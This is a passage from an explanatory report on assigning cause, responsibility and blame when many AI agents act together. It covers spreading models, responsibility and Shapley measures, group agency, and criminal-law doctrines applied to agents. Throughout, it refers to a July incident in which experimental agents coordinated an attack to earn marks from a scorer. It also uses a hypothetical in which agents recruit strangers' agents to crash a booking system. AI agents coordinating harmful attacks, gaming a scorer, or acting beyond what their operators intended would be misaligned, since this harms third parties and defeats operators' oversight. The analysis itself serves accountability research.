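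$$F(m,k) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(1 - f(j,k)\bigr).$$

For example, if an agent with three contacts shares with probability 0.2 after one of them has shared and 0.5 after two, the probability that it has shared by the time it has responded to the second is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of how things spread on networks. The results closely matched the full simulations, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for it to spread widely.

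The prediction worked only because it accounted for the number of contacts as well as the fraction that had shared. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it with a probability of at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that used only the fraction were often badly wrong. One missed a cascade that spread from under 2% of the network to about 73%.

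An investigator could use this method to ask what would have happened without the agents that one instruction set in motion. The measurements took about two million queries per post, but once they are done, the method needs no further queries. However, Baumann and Starnini used only one model, one prompt and four posts, and they point out that the match was to be expected because their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers. The July agents read one another's arguments and remembered them for hours, so their choices would have depended on far more than two numbers.

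### When there is no originating instruction

The same simulations show how a collective action can depend on many instructions without depending on any one of them. In the network with a few highly connected agents, the post that spread most easily reached half the population once about 56 of the 1,000 agents started by sharing it. Suppose 56 is a sharp threshold and 60 people had each told a different agent to share the post. With any one instruction removed, the post would still reach half the population because 59 agents would start by sharing it, but removing all 60 instructions would stop the spread.

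None of the 60 instructions passes the but-for test. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, any five of them together are a cause, because removing five leaves 55 starters, which is too few for the spread, and removing only four does not prevent it. Each instruction is therefore part of a cause, but a report would be wrong to name one of them as the origin. If 60 people had agreed on a plan beforehand, an earlier instruction might be behind all the others, and the investigator should look for one.

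In other cases no set of individual instructions explains the result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (August 2026) uses the naming game of Ashery and colleagues, which rewards matching choices, but with pairs of words instead of letters. Quadir, who describes the study for City St George's, University of London, one of the three universities behind it, reports that populations of individually neutral agents could reliably settle on one of two equally good words.

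Which word a population settled on depended on the model. Given the pair "her" and "his", populations running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while those running on GPT and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had started with nearly identical preferences. Some groups settled on the word their members individually disfavoured. Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

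This is compatible with Baumann and Starnini's findings because the two studies measured different things. An agent's preference before it has met any others is a poor guide to how it will react to a run of matches and mismatches, and in the naming game those reactions produce the result. The London team also has a mathematical theory that predicts what very large populations will do. So a collective outcome can be predictable even when nobody asked for it and no agent tested alone would show a preference for it.

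Removing one agent from a large group usually would not change the result. For every model and word pair tested, the result became more predictable as the population grew, until one word won almost every time. Some combinations needed only two agents for this, while others needed around ten thousand. In smaller groups, the winning word can depend on chance, such as which agents met early on. An early choice may then be an actual cause of the result, even though it is not an instruction.

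An investigator who can rerun a population, or model it well, can tell these cases apart by varying what is removed:

| Result of the reruns | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing one instruction usually prevents the action | That instruction is a but-for cause, and the originating one if no earlier instruction is |
| Removing any one instruction changes little, but removing several prevents the action | The instructions caused it together |
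| Changing individual instructions has little effect, but changing the model does | A disposition shared by the agents |
| The action comes and goes between identical runs | Chance played a large part |

More than one row can apply to the same case. Removing the July prompt from a single agent, even PHASEONE10841, might have changed little because of the smaller board, but removing it from every agent would almost certainly have prevented the attack. The originating instruction is therefore better understood as the prompt the agents shared than as any one agent's copy. The prompt reached them because OpenAI approved a restart of the experiments on 7 July.

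## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

A causal test gives an investigator a list of contributors, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. For the boiler failure, the list would include the tenant, the bookkeeper and the night manager. Researchers have two main ways to measure each contribution, and the two methods can give very different results for the same case.

### Two measures, one case

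Suppose one agent posts a plan and four others follow it. The plan works only if the instigator and at least two followers act, and all five do.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close each contributor came to being decisive. They count the fewest other things, $k$, that one would have to change before the outcome hinged on this contributor. Its *degree of responsibility* is then

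$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

or zero if it was not an actual cause at all. The action already hinged on the instigator, so $k$ is 0 and the instigator's degree is 1. It did not hinge on any one follower, because the other three would have been enough. But if two of those three had stayed out, the action would have needed both of the followers that remained. For each follower $k$ is therefore 2, and the degree is 1/3.

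The rule also applies to elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five voters would have to switch before any other single vote could change the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

The Shapley value, which can also divide credit among messages, starts from a total and shares it out. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it the "canonical starting point" for allocating contributions. In each order in which the five agents could join, one agent's arrival makes the action possible, and an agent's share is the fraction of orders in which it is that agent. For agent $i$ in a group $N$ of $n$ agents, the formula is

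$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $v(S)$ is 1 if the agents in $S$ could carry out the action by themselves and 0 if they could not.

The instigator makes the action possible if it arrives third, fourth or fifth, because at least two followers are already there. This happens in three-fifths of the orders, so its share is 0.6. A follower makes the action possible only if it arrives third (one-fifth of the orders) and the instigator is one of the two already there (half of those), so each follower's share is 0.1. The five shares add up to 1.

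The next table shows what happens if the plan needs more or fewer of the four followers.

| Followers needed | Instigator's degree | Each follower's degree | Instigator's Shapley share | Each follower's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The instigator does the same thing in every row, and its degree of responsibility stays at 1. Its Shapley share falls from 0.8 to 0.2 because the followers become harder to replace and so take a larger part of a fixed total.

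Degrees of responsibility have no fixed total, and in the last row they add up to 5. Shah describes the same thing happening when an agent fails only if two steps both go wrong. Testing each step alone makes each look fully responsible, so their effects add up to about 2, while the Shapley value gives each step half.

The two measures therefore suit different purposes. The degree of responsibility suits an engineer who wants to know whose change in behaviour would most easily have prevented the action. Someone dividing a fixed sum, such as a repair bill, needs shares that add up to the total, though courts have their own rules for apportioning damages.

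The measures can also rank contributors differently. The degree of responsibility depends only on the smallest set of changes that would make a contributor decisive, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out that it ignores how many such sets there are. In an example from *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025), one part of a system matters in a single combination of three parts, and another matters in hundreds of combinations of four. The first part has a higher degree of responsibility but a lower Shapley value.

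### What the numbers depend on

Both measures change if the investigator miscounts the contributors. If one person secretly runs all four followers, there are only two contributors, and the action needs both. The degree of responsibility then rises from 1/3 for each follower to 1 for that person, and the Shapley share rises from 0.4 for the four followers combined to 0.5. Someone who spreads an action over many accounts can therefore look less responsible under either measure, which is another reason to identify the operators first.

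The degree of responsibility also depends on which hypothetical situations one allows. Suppose the smaller board would have filled up without the opening message on the July board. The message has a degree of 1 if one may remove it and still keep the smaller board as quiet as it actually was. If one rules out that combination as artificial, one must also close the smaller board, which counts as a change and lowers the degree to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach the same two figures for a child whose rock breaks a bottle just before another child's rock would have.

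Shapley shares depend on what an absent contributor would have done. In the example above, an agent that stayed out did nothing. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, assume instead that it would have done its best to prevent the harm. They imagine two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. One car had good brakes, with a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the other had poor brakes, with a 0.6 chance. Even if both had braked, they would have crashed with a probability of $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. The shares are

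$$\text{good brakes: } \tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64,$$

$$\text{poor brakes: } \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24.$$

The cars' shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that they could have avoided. The car with good brakes gets a larger share because it was better able to prevent the crash. By the same reasoning, an operator that failed to use a reliable off switch would get a larger share than an operator without one. That seems fair after the event, but it gives operators little incentive to install off switches.

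Neither measure reflects wrongdoing. In one version of the boiler case, the bookkeeper's agent sends enough requests to crash the booking system by itself, while all the other agents together send too few. If we leave out the night manager, the tenant's instruction and the bookkeeper's agent each have a degree of 1 and a Shapley share of one half. The other 39 agents score zero on both measures, although they answered the same post in the same way.

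### Blame

Chockler and Halpern have a separate measure of *blame*, which takes account of what a contributor believed before acting. It is the contributor's average degree of responsibility over all the situations it thought possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_s p(s)\,r(s).$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability the contributor gave to situation $s$, and $r(s)$ is its degree of responsibility if $s$ is the true situation.

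The tenant and the night manager each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because the booking system would not have crashed if she had given no instruction or if he had taken the post down. But if she thought there was a 1% chance that her request would crash it, while he had read the company's message and thought a crash 90% likely, her blame is 0.01 and his is 0.9.

A contributor can have blame without responsibility. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

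Blame can also be based on the beliefs a contributor should have had. A doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame if judged by his actual beliefs, but a lot if judged by what he would have believed had he read the literature and checked the patient. For operators of agents, the choice between these two standards may well determine how much blame they get. Somebody who gave an agent a broad goal in 2025 could plausibly say that they never imagined it recruiting strangers' agents, but this would be much harder to say for somebody who has done so since July 2026.

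These definitions deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a contributor had, so a high figure does not yet mean that anyone acted wrongly.

Measures based on individual beliefs can also assign almost no blame to any member of a large group, even when the group's combined actions caused the harm. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. Each was right that his own restraint would have made almost no difference, so these measures assign him almost no blame.

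Friedenberg and Halpern therefore work out the blame of the group before dividing it. If coordination would have lowered the probability of the harm by $\delta$, at an extra cost of $c$, the group's blame is

$$\delta \times \frac{N-c}{N},$$

where $N$ sets how heavily cost counts. Suppose coordination would have lowered the probability by 0.8, and that $N$ is 100. If the fishermen could have agreed on limits at a cost of 25, their joint blame is 0.6. If they had no common language and the cost was 95, it is 0.04. The Shapley value then divides the total, giving each fisherman 0.006 in the easier case if they are all alike.

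How hard it is to coordinate agents depends largely on who runs them. Forty strangers who each run an agent on a public forum may have no way to reach one another. OpenAI ran all the agents in July, so it could have coordinated them far more easily, and its blame would depend mainly on what its staff should have expected. Calculating that blame would require extending the method, because it allows each agent only one action.

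### Can a group keep responsibility in one place?

It would be simpler if groups made decisions in a way that always left one contributor clearly responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove that this has a drawback. They call someone responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is *diffused* when two or more are responsible for the same outcome. For example, if the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

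Naumov and Tao show that a decision between two parties avoids diffusion only if one of them is a *dictator*, who can guarantee any result no matter what the other does. In larger groups, every procedure without diffusion is an *elected dictatorship*, in which the parties' moves always lead to a point where one of them can decide alone. For example, a planning agent might choose which of two reviewers handles a request, and that reviewer then approves or rejects it. The planner cannot guarantee either result, so only the reviewer is responsible.

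Responsibility can be diffused even when one party is a dictator. In the example, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill outright or pass it over a veto, yet responsibility for the failed bill is still diffused.

The theorems apply only when the parties act one at a time and know every earlier move. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no voter can secure the result, so nobody is responsible for it. Naumov and Tao call this a *responsibility gap* in a companion paper, *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025), and prove that when everyone knows the earlier moves, the procedures without such gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships.

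On this definition, only the instigator is responsible when all four followers act, because no follower could have stopped the other three. If two followers openly decline and the other two then act, either of the two who act could have stopped the plan, so both are responsible along with the instigator. Followers can therefore escape responsibility when more of them join in.

Designers may not want to prevent diffusion of responsibility. To launch certain American nuclear missiles, the President must give the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, because each could have prevented it. This is a good arrangement for a dangerous action, even if people later disagree about who should have refused.

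Gaps are more worrying, and changing the order in which agents act can sometimes close them. Naumov (2026), in *Responsible Mechanism Design*, also counts someone as responsible if their act made the outcome certain. He imagines three factories holding 20, 10 and 10 kilograms of a pollutant, where 15 kilograms will kill the fish in a river. If all three decide at once and only the two smaller ones dump their pollutant, nobody is responsible, because neither could have ensured alone that the fish survived, and neither made their death certain. If the smaller factories decide first, one after the other, and the first dumps its pollutant, the second knows that dumping its own will kill the fish and is responsible if it does so. A shared channel could have a similar effect if agents had to announce each risky step and read earlier announcements before acting.

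### Can the group itself be responsible?

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Interviewed in Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026), List says that to be an agent, a group must have a representation of its surroundings, have goals, and be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd flowing through a public square does not.

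List's best argument concerns harm for which no individual can be held responsible. A company can do great harm even though no employee, manager or director did enough wrong to be liable, and the law can then hold the company itself liable. He warns that if nothing comparable exists for AI systems, people may have to treat the harm they cause like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame.

The July agents arguably met List's conditions by the afternoon of 11 July, when they had a shared record of their findings and coordinators were dividing up the work. But most of the agents surveyed had joined for reasons connected with their own tasks, so the group's goal may have been just an individual goal that many agents happened to share.

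*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a more exact test. It treats a group as a collective agent if modelling the group as one rational agent with a goal predicts its behaviour, including after somebody changes the circumstances. The test involves building a detailed model of the members and a simpler model of the group as a single agent, making the same change in both, and comparing the results.

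A group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. In a common kind of machine-learning system, an actor chooses the actions that a critic will rate most highly, and the critic's only objective is to predict rewards accurately. Neither has the objective of maximising the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a simple version of this system, the two together behave like a single agent that does.

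They also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in all, voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's pollution by treating the country as one agent. The table compares the error of these predictions with the error of assuming pollution would stay the same.

| How each country decides | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 95.0% |
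| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

The same citizens can therefore form a collective agent under one voting rule and not under another. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applying the test to groups of language-model agents but have not done so. In July, someone could have told the agents that the scorer did not read transcripts, then watched whether the group dropped the attack. A single agent seeking marks presumably would have dropped it. Separate agents that each wanted marks probably would have too, and the theory allows both descriptions to be correct. Passing the test would make it useful to call the group an agent but would not show that it deserved blame.

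Storrs-Fox argues in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* that a group of people and AI agents is culpable for an action only if people play an appropriate part in bringing it about. A dog that dirties a carpet is not guilty of anything, because it cannot grasp moral matters, and many writers think the same is true of current AI systems. A company can grasp moral matters through its human members. On this view, the agents on the July board would not be culpable as a group, since no person took part in it. OpenAI could be culpable, depending on the part its human members played.

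Others would say that responsibility should always return to individuals, because somebody launched the agents and chose their goals, tools and monitoring. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who hands an unpopular decision to a committee that votes by secret ballot. No committee member is responsible for the result, but the dean is, because the dean could have decided alone. A person who hands a decision to a group of agents is in much the same position. Blaming the group could let that person avoid responsibility, and it would achieve little, since the group has no money and may not exist for long.

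Storrs-Fox answers with the example of Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients and the state covered it up. Many individuals deserve some blame, but each one's part may have been small, and he thinks only the state was fully culpable for the harm. The human members can't always be blamed as a separate group either, because, like a company's left-handed employees, they may have no goals in common outside the larger group.

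This answer is convincing for institutions but much less so for swarms. The British state could apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures. The forty agents that answered the tenant's post had no institution that could do this. When one organisation runs all the agents, it makes sense to hold it responsible, along with any staff at fault. But when strangers' agents join in, assigning individual shares of responsibility, however small, is probably the best anyone can do.

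### How people judge user, developer and AI

People who read about an incident will assign responsibility without calculating Shapley values. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the degree of responsibility matches, at least roughly, how people allocate responsibility. But the March 2026 experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* suggests that people also care whether a contributor is human.

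The experiment consisted of five online studies with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which a user and an AI contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants then rated each contributor from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each contributor.

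One study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided | User as cause | AI as cause | User's blame | AI's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hack | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asked for money, AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

When the AI had chosen the method, also choosing the goal made no significant difference to the causal ratings. Another study reversed the roles, with an AI asking a person to make money and the person deciding to hack. The person's causal rating was above 90 and the AI's was below 30, a wider gap than when the AI did the hacking.

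A further study, with 159 people, added the AI's developer. In one version, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway. Participants gave the user and the developer similar causal ratings. They blamed the user more, but thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. In the other version, the user asked only for money, and the developer had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer and the AI similar causal ratings.

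Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings, particularly when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed the AI's. Neither formula predicts this. If all three contributors were necessary, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1, so adding the developer would not lower the user's. Under the Shapley value, a third necessary contributor would lower everyone's share, including the AI's, from a half to a third. The participants seem to have moved responsibility from one human contributor to another, although nobody had asked them to divide a fixed total.

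This comparison is between separate studies, and participants in the later one were about nine years older on average, so age may explain part of the difference. All five studies used the same kind of bank-hacking story, and none involved a large group of agents.

The last study described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, the user's causal rating was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI, although the user's actions were the same. An investigator who names dozens of agents in a report may therefore make the person who instructed them seem less of a cause than if the report had described them as one system.

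## Criminal law: conspiracy, joint enterprise and acting through another

A criminal court cannot find a defendant one-tenth guilty. It has to decide whether the prosecution has proved that this person committed this offence, and for most serious offences that includes proving what the person knew or wanted. An influence graph may show that the tenant's request led to the crash of the repair company's booking system, but it can't show what she had in mind. Three versions of the boiler case differ on that point:

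- **Intended.** The tenant tells her agent to recruit enough other agents to make the booking system fail.
- **Foreseen.** She tells it to get the boiler repaired by any means. She realises that it may recruit other agents and that they may overwhelm the company, and she goes ahead anyway.
- **Unforeseen.** She asks for a repair and never thinks about other agents.

Crashing a booking system can be a crime. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to do something to a computer that you know is unauthorised, either intending to impair its operation or being reckless about whether you will. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a case about a teenager who had sent his former employer about five million emails, the court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover email sent to disrupt its system. The same reasoning could apply to requests sent through a public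 booking page. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act similarly makes it an offence to intentionally damage a computer, which includes making it unavailable.

Criminal lawyers use the word "principal" for the person who commits the crime. We use *perpetrator* here instead, to avoid confusion with the person whose goal an agent pursues.

The table gives the likely results if the tenant dealt only with her own agent and the other operators knew nothing of any plan.

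| Basis of guilt | Intended | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Helping or encouraging somebody else's crime | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Acting through an innocent agent | Guilty | Usually not guilty | Not guilty |
| Encouraging an offence, whether or not it happens | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

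### Conspiracy takes two people

A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime. The general US federal statute applies where "two or more persons conspire", a phrase the US Supreme Court quoted from an earlier version in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946). In England, the Criminal Law Act 1977 also requires agreement with at least one other person.

AI agents are not persons in law, so two agents that plan an attack together have not conspired. If the agents that divided the July attack into "lanes" had been people, they would have left prosecutors excellent evidence of a conspiracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, observes in *AI and the Law* (2025) that many of the legal problems with AI arise partly because it lacks legal personality.

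The tenant cannot conspire with her own agent either, even if it replies "Agreed". Some American states follow the Model Penal Code, a draft criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962. They can convict someone who sincerely agrees on a crime with a person who is only pretending to agree, such as an undercover police officer, but they still require a second person.

If the tenant and her neighbour had planned the booking system's crash together, they would have conspired, whatever their agents did. An agreement only to get their boilers repaired would not have been a conspiracy, even if both foresaw that the system might fail.

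### Strangers who share a hub

Suppose instead that forty people who have never heard of one another each tell an agent to bring down the company. All forty agents find the same coordinating agent on the forum and take orders from it. Prosecutors might want to charge the forty people with one large conspiracy.

The US Supreme Court's *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946) would make that difficult. Simon Brown, a broker, took a 5% commission for obtaining government-insured home improvement loans for customers who wanted the money for other things. Prosecutors charged 32 people with a single conspiracy, but the evidence showed at least eight separate groups, connected only by their use of Brown. The government compared them to spokes meeting at a common centre, and the court added that the wheel had no rim. An appeals court had already pointed out that thieves do not become partners by selling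 to the same dealer in stolen goods.

The Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the jury could easily have held one group's frauds against another. This danger would be greater with agents, because jurors in a trial over a message board might see thousands of messages between agents whose operators had nothing to do with the defendant.

The forty people would have an even better defence than Brown's customers. Each customer had at least conspired with Brown, but a coordinating agent is not a person, so each of the forty would have had no other person to conspire with. The prosecution could charge them with forty separate crimes, but not with conspiracy.

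People can conspire without knowing one another's names. In *Blumenthal v. United States* (1947), five defendants had sold whiskey above the legal maximum price. Some had never dealt with the whiskey's undisclosed owner, but the US Supreme Court treated the separate agreements as steps in one conspiracy because all five defendants knew they were helping with a larger scheme.

A flood of requests works only if many people's agents take part. Someone who reads the plan on the forum, understands this and tells their agent to join may be in much the same position as the whiskey sellers. The agents would then have carried an agreement between people, as letters can. To prove the agreement, the prosecution would have to show that the person saw and approved the plan, and the agent's transcript would probably be the best evidence. A transcript showing that the agent joined without asking its operator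 would be evidence against an agreement.

### Answering for a partner's crimes

Under US federal law, conspirators can also be guilty of crimes their partners commit. Walter and Daniel Pinkerton were brothers who had agreed to deal in whiskey without paying the tax. Walter committed the tax offences, and there was no evidence that Daniel took part in them. Daniel was in prison for something else during some of them. The US Supreme Court still upheld Daniel's conviction for Walter's offences, because Walter had committed them to further the conspiracy.

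The court said the rule does not apply if the partner's crime did not further the conspiracy, if it fell outside the scope of the plan, or if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it as a natural consequence of the agreement.

This rule applies only to conspirators, so it does not cover the tenant who foresees the crash but has not conspired with anyone. Even if she and her neighbour had agreed to crash the booking system, she would be liable only for his further *crimes*. If he also ordered his agent to break into the company's customer records, she may be guilty of that too, provided it was reasonably foreseeable. If the agent broke in on its own initiative and he neither wanted nor expected it, he has probably committed no crime for which she could be liable.

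Justice Rutledge dissented when the Court adopted the rule. He argued that Congress had defined three separate kinds of crime (committing an offence, helping with one and conspiring to commit one) and that the majority had merged them. In 2025, the *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* by Austin, Clement and colleagues asked the Supreme Court to abolish the rule. Prosecutors had claimed that the petitioner, Deon Reese, shot a man during a robbery. According to the petition, the jury rejected this but still convicted him of the crimes as the shooter's partner. The petition argues that no statute contains the rule and that judges have no power to invent crimes.

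The government opposed the petition, and the US Supreme Court (2026) declined to hear the case on 12 January. The rule remains in force, though the refusal does not mean that the judges approve of it.

The limits of Pinkerton liability depend on what judges tell juries. Antkowiak (2011), in *The Pinkerton Problem*, criticises a jury instruction that leaves out foreseeability. Under that instruction, someone who agreed to a small fraud could be guilty of much worse crimes that a partner ordered an agent to commit, even if those crimes were unforeseeable.

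### Joint enterprise in England

A person can also be guilty of helping or encouraging somebody else's crime without agreeing to anything. In many of the hardest cases, often called *joint enterprise* cases, two people set out to do one thing and one of them does something worse.

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee and a friend, Hirsi, went to a woman's house, where Hirsi stabbed her partner to death with a kitchen knife while Jogee brandished a bottle and shouted encouragement. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had taken part and had realised that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm. This followed a 1985 rule that people who joined in one crime were also guilty of a companion's further crime if they had foreseen that it might happen and carried on.

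The Supreme Court held that the courts had erred in 1985. The helper has to *intend* to help or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence from which a jury may infer that intention. The intention can be conditional. Bank robbers who carry guns may hope they won't need them, but still intend to shoot if they meet resistance.

In other respects, the judgment leaves the law broad enough to cover posts on a forum. The helper and the perpetrator need not have made an agreement. Once the prosecution has proved that somebody encouraged a crime, it does not have to show that the encouragement made any difference. The judges thought this would often be impossible to show where many people had encouraged the perpetrator. If the bookkeeper had knowingly joined an attack after reading three identical posts, the prosecution would not need to show which one had influenced him. Liability is limited,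 however, because encouragement can lose its force with time or distance, or when some overwhelming event intervenes.

But the law requires a perpetrator. If all the other operators are innocent, nobody has committed a crime that the tenant could have encouraged, so she cannot be guilty on this basis even if she wanted the crash.

The bookkeeper becomes a perpetrator if he sees the tenant's post, remembers an old quarrel with the repair company, and tells his agent to keep sending requests until the system fails. If the tenant wrote the post to get readers to crash the system, she is guilty along with him, even though they have never met. If it is clear only that she foresaw a reader might do this, a jury would have to decide whether she intended to encourage it. An instruction such as "if they ignore us, take them down" would be strong evidence that she did.

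### The wider rule in Australia

Six months later, in *Miller v The Queen* (2016), the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, considered the same question and kept the older rule. Under that rule, a person who agrees with others to commit one crime, foresees that one of them may commit another while carrying it out, and continues to take part is also guilty of the second crime. The case involved three men who had taken part in a fight in which a fourth fatally stabbed somebody. The court sent their cases back for a lower court to look at the evidence again.

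Justice Gageler disagreed, saying that the problem with the rule was "one of over-criminalisation" and that removing it would strengthen the law (quoted in University of Melbourne, *Miller v The Queen; Smith v The Queen; Presley v DPP (SA)*). Krebs (2017) argues in *Accessory liability* that the majority did little more than repeat familiar arguments for the rule.

The wider rule still would not cover the tenant in the foreseen version. It applies only to someone who has agreed with another person to commit a crime, and she was only trying to get a boiler repaired. To see where the two countries differ, suppose that she and her neighbour agree to have their agents post from stolen accounts, which is a crime. She foresees that he may also order his agent to crash the booking system. She hopes he won't, but she carries on with the plan, and he does it.

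| Situation | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| The tenant's post urges readers to crash the system, and the bookkeeper deliberately does | Guilty | Guilty |
| She foresees that a stranger may crash it, and the bookkeeper deliberately does | Guilty only if the jury infers intent | Guilty only if the jury infers intent |
| She agrees with her neighbour to use stolen accounts and foresees that he may crash the system, and he does | Guilty only if the jury infers intent | Guilty |

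The criminal codes of Queensland, Western Australia and Tasmania go further. The High Court of Australia notes that they still use a test based on probable consequences. Under this test, a person who joins an unlawful plan can be guilty of a further crime without having foreseen it. But here too, a plan shared only with an AI agent would not be enough.

English law here seems unlikely to change soon. The Law Commission's current consultation on homicide contains no provisional proposals to change this area of law, according to Libertas Chambers' *Dr Felicity Gerry KC cited in the Law Commission Consultation Paper* (2026).

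### Acting through an innocent agent

A tenant who deliberately crashes the booking system through strangers' agents cannot be convicted under any of these doctrines, because each requires a second person who shares in the wrongdoing. The much older doctrine of *innocent agency* has no such requirement. Under it, someone who uses a child or a person they have deceived to commit a crime counts as having committed it themselves.

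In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted to kill her baby gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, telling her it was medicine. The nurse decided not to use it and left it on the mantelpiece. The nurse's small child later gave it to the baby, who died. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had never asked the child to do anything.

The tenant who wants the crash is in a similar position. She did not choose the bookkeeper's agent or know that it existed, but it did what she had set out to bring about. The law would probably treat the agent's requests as hers, and the bookkeeper's innocence would not change that.

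The wording of this doctrine varies, and some versions suit AI agents better than others:

- **US federal law.** Under 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), a person who "willfully causes an act to be done" is guilty if the act would have been a crime had that person or another performed it. Nothing in this phrase requires a human to have carried out the act.
- **The Model Penal Code.** It covers someone who causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to commit the act. An AI agent is not a person, so a court might have to treat it as a tool instead, like the program Lennon used to send his emails.
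- **The Computer Misuse Act.** For the offence of impairing a computer, doing an act includes causing it to be done.

Under English law, a free and informed choice by another adult can break the link between a person's act and the harm that follows. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had supplied heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when the buyer injected it himself and died. This rule covers only the choices of responsible people, so it does not apply to an AI agent's choice of methods. It does apply to the bookkeeper who knowingly joins the attack. His requests are his own crime, and the tenant's guilt for them would depend on the law of helping and encouraging. An investigator therefore has to find out what each operator knew, even after establishing that one instruction set all their agents in motion.

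The tenant would not be guilty of everything the agents did. If one of them stole customers' bank details during the attack, she would not have intended the theft. Under the Model Penal Code, for crimes that require a purpose, the actual result must involve the same kind of harm as the intended one and must not be too remote or accidental. A crash caused by unexpected agents at an unexpected hour would probably meet this test, but the theft would not.

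### When foresight is enough

In the foreseen version, the outcome depends on the offence. If the offence requires intention, foreseeing a risk is not enough, though an English jury may find that a defendant who knew a result was virtually certain intended it. Other offences require only recklessness, which broadly means knowing of a risk and unreasonably taking it.

Under the Computer Misuse Act, recklessness about the crash is enough, but the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised. Agents that request an urgent visit because somebody wants a boiler repaired are probably using the booking system as the company allows. A tenant who merely foresees that too many agents may do this is therefore unlikely to be guilty.

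Suppose, though, that she told her agent to log in with a leaked staff password so that her request would go to the front of the queue. She would know that this was unauthorised. If she also realised that the agent might share the password with others who might bring the system down, recklessness about the crash could be enough. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has a comparable offence of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage.

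Foresight counts for more in these offences, as under the Australian rule, because the defendant has already chosen to do something unlawful. It is much harder to convict a person who gives a lawful instruction and foresees only that an agent might misuse it.

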